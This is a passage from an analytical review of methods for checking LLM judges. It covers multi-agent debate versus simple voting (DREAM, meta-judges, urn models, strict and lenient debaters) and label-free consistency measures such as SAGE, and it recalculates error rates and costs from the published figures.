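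How the prompt presents the debaters to each other also matters. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that 32.0% of initial disagreements ended in false consensus when the prompts described a more positive relation between the debaters, compared with 11.2% otherwise. This gives some support to DREAM's opposed starting positions, although the experiment used a different task.

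### False consensus in a large benchmark

Ban and colleagues used DREAM to build BRIDGE, a corrected version of seven existing search collections. They ran 25 search systems on 3,657 questions and gathered the top ten passages from each. After the filter by three models, 116,622 items remained. The debaters disagreed on 4,056 of them, or 3.5%, the same escalation rate as in the test. DREAM and the crowdworkers labelled 29,824 new passages as relevant, compared with 6,976 in the original collections.

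Paying crowdworkers to judge the escalated items cost about $506, while having people label the whole pool would have cost about $11,700 at Ban and colleagues' estimate of 10 cents per item. With the crowdworkers' pay included, DREAM is about 20 times cheaper than human labelling. Ban and colleagues say it is 200 times cheaper because they count only the computing cost, which comes to about $55 here. The crowdworkers may have decided hastily. At the stated pay of $7.50 an hour, $506 buys 67 hours, or 20 seconds for each of the 12,168 individual verdicts. In that time a worker had to read a question, its answers, a passage of typically 60 to 150 words, and two arguments of up to 100 words each.

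Ban and colleagues do not estimate how many of the 29,824 new labels are wrong, but their test results allow a rough calculation. Suppose that the accuracy on each class was the same in BRIDGE as in the test. If $T$ of the 116,622 passages are truly relevant, the number labelled relevant should be

$$0.984\,T + 0.081\,(116{,}622 - T) = 29{,}824$$

This gives a $T$ of about 22,600. The other 94,000 passages are irrelevant, and 8.1% of them, or about 7,600, would be mislabeled as relevant. That is roughly a quarter of the new "relevant" labels.

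DREAM can have a balanced accuracy of 95% and still produce this many wrong labels because there are about four irrelevant passages for every relevant one. Even a modest error rate on the irrelevant passages wrongly labels thousands of them relevant. DREAM would have missed only about 360 relevant passages. In total, about 8,000 labels would have been wrong, nearly twice the number of items that people saw.

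This estimate is uncertain. The 8.1% error rate comes from fewer than 500 irrelevant items, so sampling error alone means that anywhere from about 18% to 35% of the new labels could be wrong. If the pool also included the 6,976 original passages, the central estimate falls slightly, to 23%. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. With 212 relevant items and the stated accuracies, DREAM should have labelled at most about 250 test items as relevant, but the experiment on the order of opinions lists 269. If both 212 and 269 are correct, at least 57 of the 269 labels (21%) were wrong, even though relevant passages are more common in the test set than the estimate implies they are in BRIDGE.

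Human labels would not have solved the problem. The crowdworkers accepted 10.1% of irrelevant passages in the test, slightly more than DREAM did. If they had labelled all of BRIDGE with that accuracy, about 30% of their "relevant" labels would be wrong. Having people review only the passages that DREAM labels relevant would make more sense, since its "irrelevant" labels would be wrong less than 1% of the time. At 10 cents per item, this would cost about $3,000. The review would remove most of the false additions if people and debaters make different mistakes, but fewer if they make mistakes on the same passages.

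Such errors would also distort a test of candidate judges. On these assumptions, a judge that labelled every item in BRIDGE correctly would match only 93% of the labels. A worse judge that shared Llama's tendency to answer "relevant" could score higher.

DREAM's escalation rate may also be unusually low, because its task has detailed written rules and only two possible labels. CollabEval's debaters, who used a five-point scale, initially disagreed far more often. A team judging a criterion such as helpfulness would probably have to send more items to people.

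### What a transcript does to its readers

The crowdworkers in DREAM see the debaters' final arguments before they decide. To measure the effect, Ban and colleagues had three crowdworkers label escalated items with the arguments and without them:

| | Fleiss' kappa | Accuracy on irrelevant items | Accuracy on relevant items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the debate | 0.50 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 87.3% |
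| With the debate | 0.62 | 89.3% | 94.6% | 92.0% |

Fleiss' kappa is the version of kappa for more than two raters. Readers of the debate agreed more with each other and with the reference labels. Ban and colleagues don't give the number of items, so we can't tell how precise these figures are. If the reference labels come from the same expert procedure as in the main test, the experts had also read arguments by a Llama model. Some of the gain in accuracy could then come from the same kind of argument persuading both groups.

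Other experiments suggest that at least part of the gain is real. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they could not read. Without help, people chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time. They were correct 78% of the time when a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, and 88% when two models argued for opposite answers. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. DREAM's crowdworkers can read the passage, so they have less to gain from a debate, but they can also check every claim against the text.

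People also bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after three rounds with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two copies of the model argued opposite sides. With a single adviser, which argued for the truth about half the time, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate did better than the adviser by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, but only by 4.7 among sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

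One-sided advice harmed people who were already right the most. When the single adviser argued against their answer, only 49.3% of them still gave it at the end. Debate also misled people, but less often. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

Suggestions without any argument can also change people's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. When people worked alone, a majority of five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. The suggestions did not make the workers faster.

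The change had a large effect on GPT-4's measured quality. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, which combines missed and wrongly added labels into a number from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. A candidate judge's score could likewise be too high if the people who settle the disputed items have just read arguments from the same model or a closely related one.

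#### Agreement without accuracy

Schroeder and colleagues also point out that annotators who receive the same suggestions will agree more with each other, whether or not the suggestions are right. The same applies to people who read the same debate. Let $a_i$ be the probability that a reader labels item $i$ correctly, and suppose there are two possible labels. Two readers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their average agreement over all items is

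$$\overline{a_i^2 + (1-a_i)^2} = 1 - 2\bar{a}(1-\bar{a}) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(a_i)$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average accuracy. Agreement can therefore rise because readers have become more accurate, or because the variance has grown, meaning that they are now nearly all right on some items and nearly all wrong on others. A persuasive transcript can do the latter.

Suppose that without a transcript every reader is right 80% of the time on every item, and that both labels are equally common. Suppose also that the debate makes the right side look stronger on 80% of items, and that readers who see the transcript are right 95% of the time on those items. On the other 20%, the wrong side looks stronger, and these readers are right only 20% of the time.

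| | Without the transcript | With the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| One reader is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two readers agree | 68% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| The majority of three is right | 90% | 82% |

Kappa doubles while individual accuracy stays the same, and the majority verdict gets worse. With the transcript, readers make mistakes on the same items, so they can no longer outvote each other's errors. The rise in kappa from 0.50 to 0.62 in DREAM is therefore not evidence of better labels by itself. The case for showing the debate depends on the rise in balanced accuracy, which is measured against the expert labels.

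A stronger test would use experts who had not seen any model's arguments. Annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their writers, record a first verdict before they see the model's output. If annotators also record a verdict before reading a debate, a team can count how often the transcript changes it and have someone else review those items.

Whether people see the debate matters even more when they check items on which the debaters agreed. A transcript of a disagreement contains arguments for both labels, but when the debaters have agreed, their final arguments all support the same label, much like those of the single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. If that label is wrong, the transcript could persuade the person checking it to accept the mistake. People who label an audit sample to measure false consensus should therefore not see the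 debates.

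## Whether discussion improves on a simple vote

Pooling several verdicts can raise accuracy without discussion, because the other models can outvote one that is wrong. ScaleEval and DREAM compare the whole procedure with single models or with people, so their results don't separate the effect of pooling from that of discussion. A vote also takes less computation, because it needs only one call per model, while each round of discussion adds another call per model with a longer prompt.

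### Keeping or discarding a judge's verdicts

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) compares voting and discussion directly. GPT-4o-mini first judged 350 pairs from JudgeBench, and 61.7% of its verdicts matched the answer key. Other models then acted as meta-judges, reading each verdict with its explanation and scoring it from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Accuracy and logical soundness had a weight of 0.2 each, completeness and relevance 0.15 each, and fairness, clarity and impact 0.1 each. The procedure kept only verdicts with a weighted score above 4.5. The paper measures success by *precision*, the share of kept verdicts that are right.

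Two meta-judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked together in three ways. In the vote, a majority of the models, which here means both, had to score a verdict above 4.5. In the average, the mean of their scores had to be above 4.5. In the discussion, each model read the other's assessment before voting, which doubled the cost.

| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
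|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts, unfiltered | 62.3% | 52.0% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini checking its own verdicts | 73.7% | 60.9% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Vote | 79.1% | 69.2% | 80.0% | 85.7% | 77.3% |
| Average | 75.0% | 70.3% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 75.6% |
| Discussion, then vote | 71.6% | 68.6% | 80.4% | 75.0% | 72.6% |

Discussion did worse than the vote in three of the four subjects. Using another model to summarise the discussion lowered overall precision to 65.4%. Adding a third debater or assigning roles such as expert and critic also lowered it slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' opinions converge as they talk, which removes the variety that helps with very difficult items.

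Precision doesn't show how many right verdicts each method discarded. Li and colleagues don't report how many verdicts each method kept, but some of their percentages match only one or two possible counts. On knowledge questions, 96 of the 154 verdicts were right. The discussion's precision of 71.62% must mean that it kept 74 verdicts, 53 of them right, so it discarded 43 right verdicts and kept 21 of the 58 wrong ones. The vote's 79.07% must be either 34 right out of 43 kept or 68 out of 86. If it was 34 out of 43, the vote may have been more precise simply because it kept fewer verdicts. In either case, the margin of error on the difference between the two methods is 13 to 16 points, about twice the difference itself.

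Averaging the two models' scores may work better than it appears to. When both models score a verdict above 4.5, their average is also above 4.5, so with the same scores, averaging keeps every verdict that the vote keeps and possibly more. The overall figures don't show which method is better, because they weight each subject by its number of questions and don't account for how many verdicts each method kept.

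Li and colleagues also chose the two meta-judges after testing four models with three sets of scoring instructions on the same 350 items, so the scores for all three ways of combining them are probably too high. The best single meta-judge in those tests, Claude with detailed instructions, reached 70.2%, which is a fairer baseline than 68.9%.

A team using this method to check a judge would have to decide what to do with the discarded verdicts. If people reviewed them, they would have to review 80 of the 154 knowledge items (52%), and 28% of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong. If the team dropped them, it would overestimate GPT-4o-mini's accuracy as 72%, when the model was right on 62% of all the knowledge items.

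### Why the average debater may learn nothing

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. Its model treats each debater as if it had an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible verdict. The probability that a debater gives a verdict equals that colour's share of the balls in its urn. After each round, the debater adds one ball of the matching colour for each verdict it saw, including its own.

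Suppose that a debater's urn holds $n$ balls, a share $p$ of them for the right verdict, and that $m$ identical debaters all see each other's verdicts. If $c$ of the $m$ verdicts are right, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{np + c}{n + m}$$

Each debater is right with probability $p$, so the expected value of $c$ is $mp$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{np + mp}{n + m} = p$$

A debate may move everyone towards the right verdict or away from it, but on average the share of debaters who hold that verdict stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. If discussion doesn't make the average debater more accurate, any improvement over a single model has to come from the vote.

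The result depends on how debaters treat each other's arguments. In this model, a right verdict with a careful argument adds one ball to the urn, and so does a wrong verdict with a careless one. Consider an example with two possible verdicts, where three debaters each start with three balls for the right verdict and two for the wrong one. The table shows the results before discussion and after one exchange, under three assumptions about what a verdict adds to the urn.

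| | One debater is right | The majority is right | All three agree | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 60.0% | 64.8% | 28.0% | 22.9% |
| All verdicts add one ball | 60.0% | 64.2% | 31.4% | 24.8% |
| Right verdicts add two | 66.3% | 72.4% | 37.3% | 14.4% |
| Wrong verdicts add two | 53.5% | 54.7% | 31.3% | 40.9% |

If debaters give right and wrong verdicts equal weight, one exchange makes the majority slightly less accurate, because seeing the same verdicts makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. Discussion is more accurate than a simple vote if right verdicts carry more weight, perhaps because the debaters can check the arguments for them, and less accurate if wrong verdicts carry more weight, perhaps because they sound more convincing.

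Agreement rises in all three cases, so a falling escalation rate doesn't show which one applies. With equal weights, each further round makes unanimous agreement more likely, on wrong answers as well as right ones.

Voting assumes that the right verdict on an item is the one the debaters are most likely to give. If independent debaters are each right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. But if the debaters all lean toward the wrong verdict, for instance because they prefer longer responses, adding votes makes the majority less accurate. If each debater is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Discussion that weights all debaters equally doesn't remove such a bias either.

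The martingale result can also fail when debaters see only some of the others, as in a ring where each reads its two neighbours, or when the debaters differ, as in ScaleEval, which uses three different models. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief still stays level if everyone hears everyone and all the urns are the same size, where urn size represents how hard a debater is to sway. Suppose one debater is right 90% of the time and two are right 50% of the time, which averages 63%. If the better debater has 20 balls and the others have five each, the average rises to 66% after one exchange. If the better one has five and the others have 20 each, it falls to 61%. Discussion among unequal debaters therefore helps when the better ones are also harder to sway.

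### Votes and debates on seven tasks

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model on seven tasks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common sense. One task is close to judging because the models chose between two responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows accuracy for debates in which every debater read what all the others wrote.

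| | Qwen2.5 7B, all tasks | Qwen2.5 7B, preferences | Llama 3.1 8B, all tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 47.7% | 62.0% | 44.4% |
| Vote of five | 76.9% | 48.7% | 72.4% | 49.7% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 49.7% | 69.3% | 52.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 50.7% | 67.6% | 52.7% |

The vote scores higher on average and debate scores higher on the preference task, but the preference results are weak evidence because all of them are close to the 50% that guessing would give, and 300 pairs leave a margin of error of almost 6 points. In a further test with three copies of GPT-4, the vote matched 56.1% of the preferences and three rounds of debate matched 54.6%. Neither result shows whether discussion helps debaters that are good at the task.

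One task also distorts the Qwen average. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of debate. Without arithmetic, the Qwen vote averages 73.2% and two rounds of debate average 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points. These results suggest that discussion usually didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it a lot.

The damage doesn't fit the martingale result, which predicts that the average debater stays as accurate as before. Choi and colleagues tracked average accuracy from the first exchange to the fifth and found it roughly flat on most tasks, although Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on logic. But these figures begin after the first exchange. On arithmetic, a single Qwen model solved 81.4% of the problems before any discussion, while the debaters averaged 54.0% after one exchange. On school mathematics, the corresponding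 figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. The urn model therefore describes the later rounds better than the first, where most of the accuracy loss on these two tasks occurred.

Debate's advantage in some earlier studies may be due to how software extracted the models' answers. With an extraction rule from previous work, Qwen scored 75.3% on school mathematics with debate and 67.0% with a vote. When Choi and colleagues told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older rule had apparently missed many correct answers from models that had not yet debated. The same could happen with judges, since a verdict that the software can't read looks like an error or a refusal.

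### Why the strict debater wins

Debate can have a larger error than a single judge when one debater is harder to persuade. In Song and colleagues' experiment, this happened with strict and lenient debaters on both the essays and the summaries, while two neutral debaters came closer to the single judge's error. The next table adds each procedure's average score and its rank correlation with the human scores.

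| | Essays, average score | Essays, rank correlation | Summaries, average score | Summaries, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | | 4.29 | |
| One judge | 3.35 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.417 |
| Strict and lenient debate | 2.90 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.409 |
| Neutral debate | 3.25 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.447 |

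Averaging the strict and lenient judges' scores without discussion would give 3.15 on the essays and 3.95 on the summaries. The debate's averages are lower by 0.25 and 0.12. Both debaters were supposed to consider the other's case, but the lenient one conceded more. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the strict debater was told to accept only strengths it could verify in the text, while the lenient debater was told to lower any score it had given without evidence.

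Song and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the strict role rather than the discussion. This fits the errors, which depend heavily on the average score. Because people scored generously, the lenient judge alone had lower errors than the neutral judge on both tasks (0.582 and 0.498). The rank correlations suggest that the discussion played a larger part. On the essays, the strict judge alone ranked almost as well as the neutral judge, and the lenient judge was only slightly worse. The debate between them ranked worse than either, although averaging two imperfect rankings normally improves them. Neutral debaters also ranked the essays worse than the single judge. A team can use a small human sample to correct scores that are uniformly too low, but not to correct a wrong order.

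#### Hiding the scores

One possible explanation for the convergence is *anchoring*, where a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. To test this, Song and colleagues removed all the numbers from the messages and let the debaters read only each other's reasons. The error rose further, to 1.040 on the essays and 0.994 on the summaries, and the final gap between the two debaters more than doubled on both tasks. The scores had apparently made each debater's position clearer to the other. Hiding them is therefore not a promising way to improve a debate, at least for debaters with these roles.

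#### Neutral and mixed debaters

The neutral debate is a weak test of discussion. The two copies had the same prompt and ran at temperature 0, so they must often have started with the same scores and had little to discuss. The effect of debate also varied between models, which the average doesn't show. On the summaries, three of the six models had a lower error after a neutral debate than as a single judge. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, which did much worse after the debate, the average error was 0.60 for the single judge and 0.56 for the debate. Qwen3.5 27B improved on both tasks.

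Mixing models did not remove the problem of the strict role, and the error depended on which model played it. On the essays, the error was 1.143 with a strict Qwen3.5 9B and a lenient Gemma 3 27B, and 0.746 with the roles swapped. Gemma alone had an error of 0.528.

How quickly debaters agreed was also a poor guide to the quality of their scores. On the essays, the two copies of Qwen3.5 9B started a point apart. After one exchange they were within 0.09 points of each other, but far below the human scores. The two copies of Gemma 3 27B also ended close together, but near the human average.

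### Following the majority

Debaters often side with the majority, in which case discussion gives the same result as a vote. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that when debaters began split and ended unanimous, discussion overturned the initial majority in only 17% to 27% of cases.

This limits how much discussion can gain over a vote. Suppose that there are two possible verdicts, that the debate reverses the majority on a share $r$ of the items with an initial split, and that the minority was right on a share $g$ of those reversals. Accuracy on the split items then changes by

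$$r(2g - 1)$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $g = 0.6$, discussion raises accuracy on the split items by 4 points. If the debaters split on 30% of all items, the overall gain is 1.2 points, and a test would need thousands of labelled items to detect it reliably. Discussion lowers accuracy if the minority is right on fewer than half of the reversals.

When the debaters are reasonably good, the majority is right more often than not, so following it isn't necessarily a mistake. Choi and colleagues improved debate by making the debaters conform more. In one version, a debater kept its answer if it matched the previous majority. In another, it copied the majority's answer 30% of the time. These changes raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8%, respectively. A vote without any discussion had reached 76.9%, so the changes mostly brought debate back to the vote's result.

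Conformity does more harm in a system that sends disagreements to people, because it hides those disagreements. Choi and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu in which debaters converged on the majority opinion even when it was a common misconception. A plain vote would have made the same mistake, but any dissent in the first round would have been a reason to send the item to a person.

A judge that reads a debate may also be affected by it. *The Formalism Trap* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports an adversarial experiment with simulated peers in which signs of conformity were among the strongest predictors of a judge praising the evidence for an answer it had marked wrong.

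### When discussion can help

Several studies report that debate brings verdicts closer to human ones. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested debaters with different personas on open-ended questions and on generated text. Their debates were more accurate than single judges and correlated better with human assessments. Giving every debater the same role description could make the results worse. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, whose neutral debaters did better than those with roles, but the two studies used different kinds of roles. A persona can lead a debater to notice something the others overlook, whereas "strict" and "lenient" are instructions to score lower or higher.

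ChatEval's gain also includes the effect of pooling the debaters' judgments. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) explains that ChatEval ends with a majority vote, or an average if the task calls for a numerical score. Measuring how much the discussion contributed would require a comparison with the same debaters' initial votes. The review also reports that when models stated their confidence, weighting their votes by a calibrated version of it worked slightly better than counting all votes equally.

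In *DEBATE*, Kim, Kim and Yoon (2024) assigned one model to act as devil's advocate and criticise the others' arguments. Their system substantially outperformed earlier methods on SummEval, the collection from which Song and colleagues took their summaries, and on TopicalChat, a set of dialogues. The two SummEval results are compatible because a system can beat earlier methods through better prompts or additional model calls, while Song and colleagues held the task and scoring criteria fixed and compared debate with a single judge. A critic who has to find specific faults may also do less damage than one who has to give low scores.

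The urn example suggests that discussion should help most when debaters can check an argument, because a right verdict then carries more weight than a wrong one. DREAM's results fit this, since its debaters can compare every claim with a short passage, and balanced accuracy rose by about 3 points with a second round. ScaleEval's largest gain over its best debater was in mathematics. Choi and colleagues show how much discussion could help if debaters always recognised a right answer. They used the answer key to lock each debater's answer as soon as it was correct, and Qwen's average rose to 82.9% after five rounds, 6 points above the vote.

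A checkable answer doesn't guarantee that discussion will help. Discussion harmed Qwen most on arithmetic, which is as easy to check as any task. The debaters had to recognise the right calculation among the others, and these small models often failed. Larger models should be better at this. With Qwen2.5 32B, two rounds of debate scored 94.0% on school mathematics, almost the same as the vote's 94.3%, so discussion no longer did harm but still didn't help.

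A debater can't safely judge an argument by how confident the other model is. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one model argued for a score on student essays, another criticised the argument, and a third graded their reasoning. Confidence, measured from word probabilities, was about twice as closely related to reasoning quality for the first model as for the critic. Critics are useful for finding errors, but they may be as confident in an unfounded objection as in a sound one.

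Debate might also improve on a vote when the debaters know different things. Choi and colleagues assigned personas, such as doctor and psychologist, to copies of Qwen2.5 7B. After two rounds of debate, the copies answered 84.2% of medical questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for the vote, a difference of only five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, debaters with personas scored 80.3%, compared with 93.7% for the vote. Personas don't give a model new information, so debaters trained on different data, or with access to different documents, would be a better test.

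A debate that starts with independent verdicts already contains a vote, so a team can measure the value of discussion on its own task without extra model calls. With human labels for a random sample of items, it can compare the accuracy of the first-round majority with that of the final verdicts. If the two are about equal, the team can stop after the first round and send every initial disagreement to a person. This saves computation and prevents justified disagreements from disappearing during discussion, but people may have to review many more items, because judges that vote independently can disagree on most items, as they did in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*.

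## Checking judges without any human labels

A team without human labels or an answer key can still test whether a judge contradicts itself. To do this, Feng, Wang and colleagues built SAGE, the test suite in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Other researchers create labels without people, either by taking a majority vote of models or by damaging good texts in known ways.

### Two measures of contradiction

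In SAGE, the judge compares every pair of answers to a question twice, once in each order. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ when $i$ comes first, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. If the order makes no difference, $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$. The first measure, *intra-pair instability*, is the share of pairs for which this fails. With $n$ answers:

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[\,y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\,]$$

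The second measure, *weak total order violation* (TOV), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking that allows ties.

Suppose that a judge compares four answers, which makes six pairs and twelve verdicts:

| Pair | Winner in the order shown | Winner with the order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A |
| B, C | B | B |
| A, C | C | C |
| A, D | A | D |
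| B, D | B | B |
| C, D | C | C |

Only the verdicts on A and D contradict each other, so the IPI is 1/6, or 17%. Fixing that pair takes one changed verdict. The verdicts on each of the other pairs agree, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no ranking allows. Letting B beat A in both orders takes two more changes and gives the ranking B, C, A, D, so the TOV is 3.

SAGE uses six answers per question, which gives 15 pairs and 30 verdicts. Each contradictory pair needs at least one change, so the TOV can't be lower than 15 times the IPI. In practice it is only slightly higher. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15 times the IPI is 1.08 on the easy set and the TOV is 1.09. On the hard set, they are 3.75 and 4.08. The TOV therefore mostly counts contradictions already included in the IPI, and cycles like the one in the example add little.

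### Results for 13 judges

The 650 questions come from RewardBench 2 and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Six models wrote the answers in the easy set, and one model wrote those in the hard set. Feng and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and the table shows seven of them.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
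| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 1.92 | 6.08 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 2.49 | 7.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 4.43 | 7.69 |

A judge that picked one of the two answers at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs, so GPT-4o-mini was no more consistent than random choice on the hard set. However, this comparison puts a judge that uses ties at a slight disadvantage, because SAGE counts a tie in only one of the two orders as a contradiction.

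The scores are highly repeatable. When Feng and colleagues ran two Qwen models ten times each, the IPI varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. They also had a judge evaluate 800 pairs 20 times each, and estimated that at least 97% of single verdicts match the judge's usual one. At that rate, random variation would make at most about 6% of pairs contradictory, so most of the contradictions on the hard set must come from the order of the answers.

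To see whether consistent judges are also accurate, Feng and colleagues compared the SAGE scores with error rates on labelled data. The rank correlations were 0.80 for IPI and 0.79 for TOV on the adversarial part of LLMBar, and 0.89 and 0.88 on the 599 SAGE questions with labels from RewardBench 2. These correlations are strong, but they come from only 13 judges, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 is wide, from about 0.45 to 0.94. The judges also range from very weak to strong, so the result mainly shows that SAGE can separate weak judges from strong ones. The result is less useful for choosing between similar judges. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, was more consistent than GPT-5 Chat on both sets, but it would be surprising if it were also more accurate.

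Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run on one set costs less than $7, compared with about $82,000 for human verdicts. They assume a cheap model at $0.15 per million input tokens. Reading the hard set costs $5.59 at that price, and would cost ten times as much with a judge at ten times the price. The comparison with people also overstates SAGE's savings, since nobody would need 19,500 human verdicts to check one judge.

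### Consistent but wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself. The longer answer wins in both orders, and lengths always form a ranking, so its IPI and TOV are both zero. A judge that calls every pair a tie also gets a perfect score.

The length rule is a realistic comparison. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) found that, with one prompt and one family of models, judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters matched human preferences no better than this rule. SAGE would rank the rule above all 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

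The relation between consistency and accuracy is easy to work out if there are no ties. Let $c$ be the share of contradictory pairs. On each of these, exactly one of the judge's two verdicts is right. If the judge is right on a share $g$ of the remaining pairs, its accuracy over all verdicts is

$$\frac{c}{2} + (1-c)\,g$$

A perfectly consistent judge with $g = 0.6$ is right 60% of the time. A judge that contradicts itself on 20% of pairs but has $g = 0.9$ is right 82% of the time, although SAGE would rank it below the first judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, where $c$ is 0.25, the formula allows any accuracy from 12.5% to 87.5%.

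SAGE can therefore show that a judge is bad but not that it is good. Feng and colleagues similarly note that the TOV gives a minimum number of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.08 changes out of 30 verdicts mean that at least 13.6% of its verdicts on the hard set are wrong. Even this minimum assumes that the right verdicts form a ranking. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a careful judge might call both pairs ties and still prefer A to C, which SAGE would count as a violation.

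Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Feng and colleagues had a model write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, two measures of inconsistency fell, IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Fixing the criteria helps if they are good, but a judge would also become more consistent by applying the same bad criteria to every pair.

Training can also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Five of the six specially trained judges in the study contradicted themselves less on the hard set than the models they were built from. However, Feng and colleagues found strange labels in JudgeLM-100K, the data used to train two of the six. One item asks whether eating too many eggs can give you "the runs". The answer "no" scored 2 out of 10, while a long answer made up mostly of unrelated questions scored 4. A judge that learned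 this preference well would consistently favor the wrong answer in similar cases.

A judge's measured consistency also depends on the test. Feng and colleagues also had the judges score each answer separately, then checked whether the answer with the higher score won the direct comparison. On the hard set, Llama 3.1 8B came third of 13 on this measure, matching on 40.3% of pairs, although it had contradicted itself most often when the order of the answers changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth, at 32.5%. Random scores without ties would match about half the time, so tied scores probably explain why the best judge, GPT-5 Chat, matched on only 41.5%.

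### Panels and debates

Feng and colleagues also tested whether groups of models are more consistent than single models. Their panels combined the independent verdicts of three different models. Their debates used ChatEval, with several copies of one model playing a critic, a psychologist and a scientist. The table shows the share of contradictory pairs.

| Procedure | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
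| Best of three strong judges | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Panel of all three | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best of three weaker judges | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Panel of all three | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, explanation then verdict | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, verdict only | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| ChatEval with Qwen3 4B | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, explanation then verdict | 16.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, verdict only | 18.0% | 64.9% |
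| ChatEval with Qwen3 30B | 26.1% | 51.8% |

The panels reduced IPI and TOV by 2% to 15% compared with their best member, a modest gain of at most 1.7 percentage points of IPI. ChatEval made the judge less consistent in three of the four published comparisons. The exception was Qwen3 30B on the hard set, which became more consistent.

That one success depends on the baseline. On the hard set, the single Qwen3 30B has an IPI of 0.649 in the comparison with ChatEval but 0.413 in the main results. The higher figure matches a separate test in which the judges gave a verdict without an explanation. ChatEval's debaters write out their reasons, so a judge that also gives reasons is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, debate did worse in all four cases.

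Feng and colleagues tried one round of debate instead of two, a different role for one debater, and letting all debaters speak at once. Every version did worse than the single judge they used for comparison. But the results don't isolate the effect of discussion, because the panels used different models and the debates used copies of a single model.

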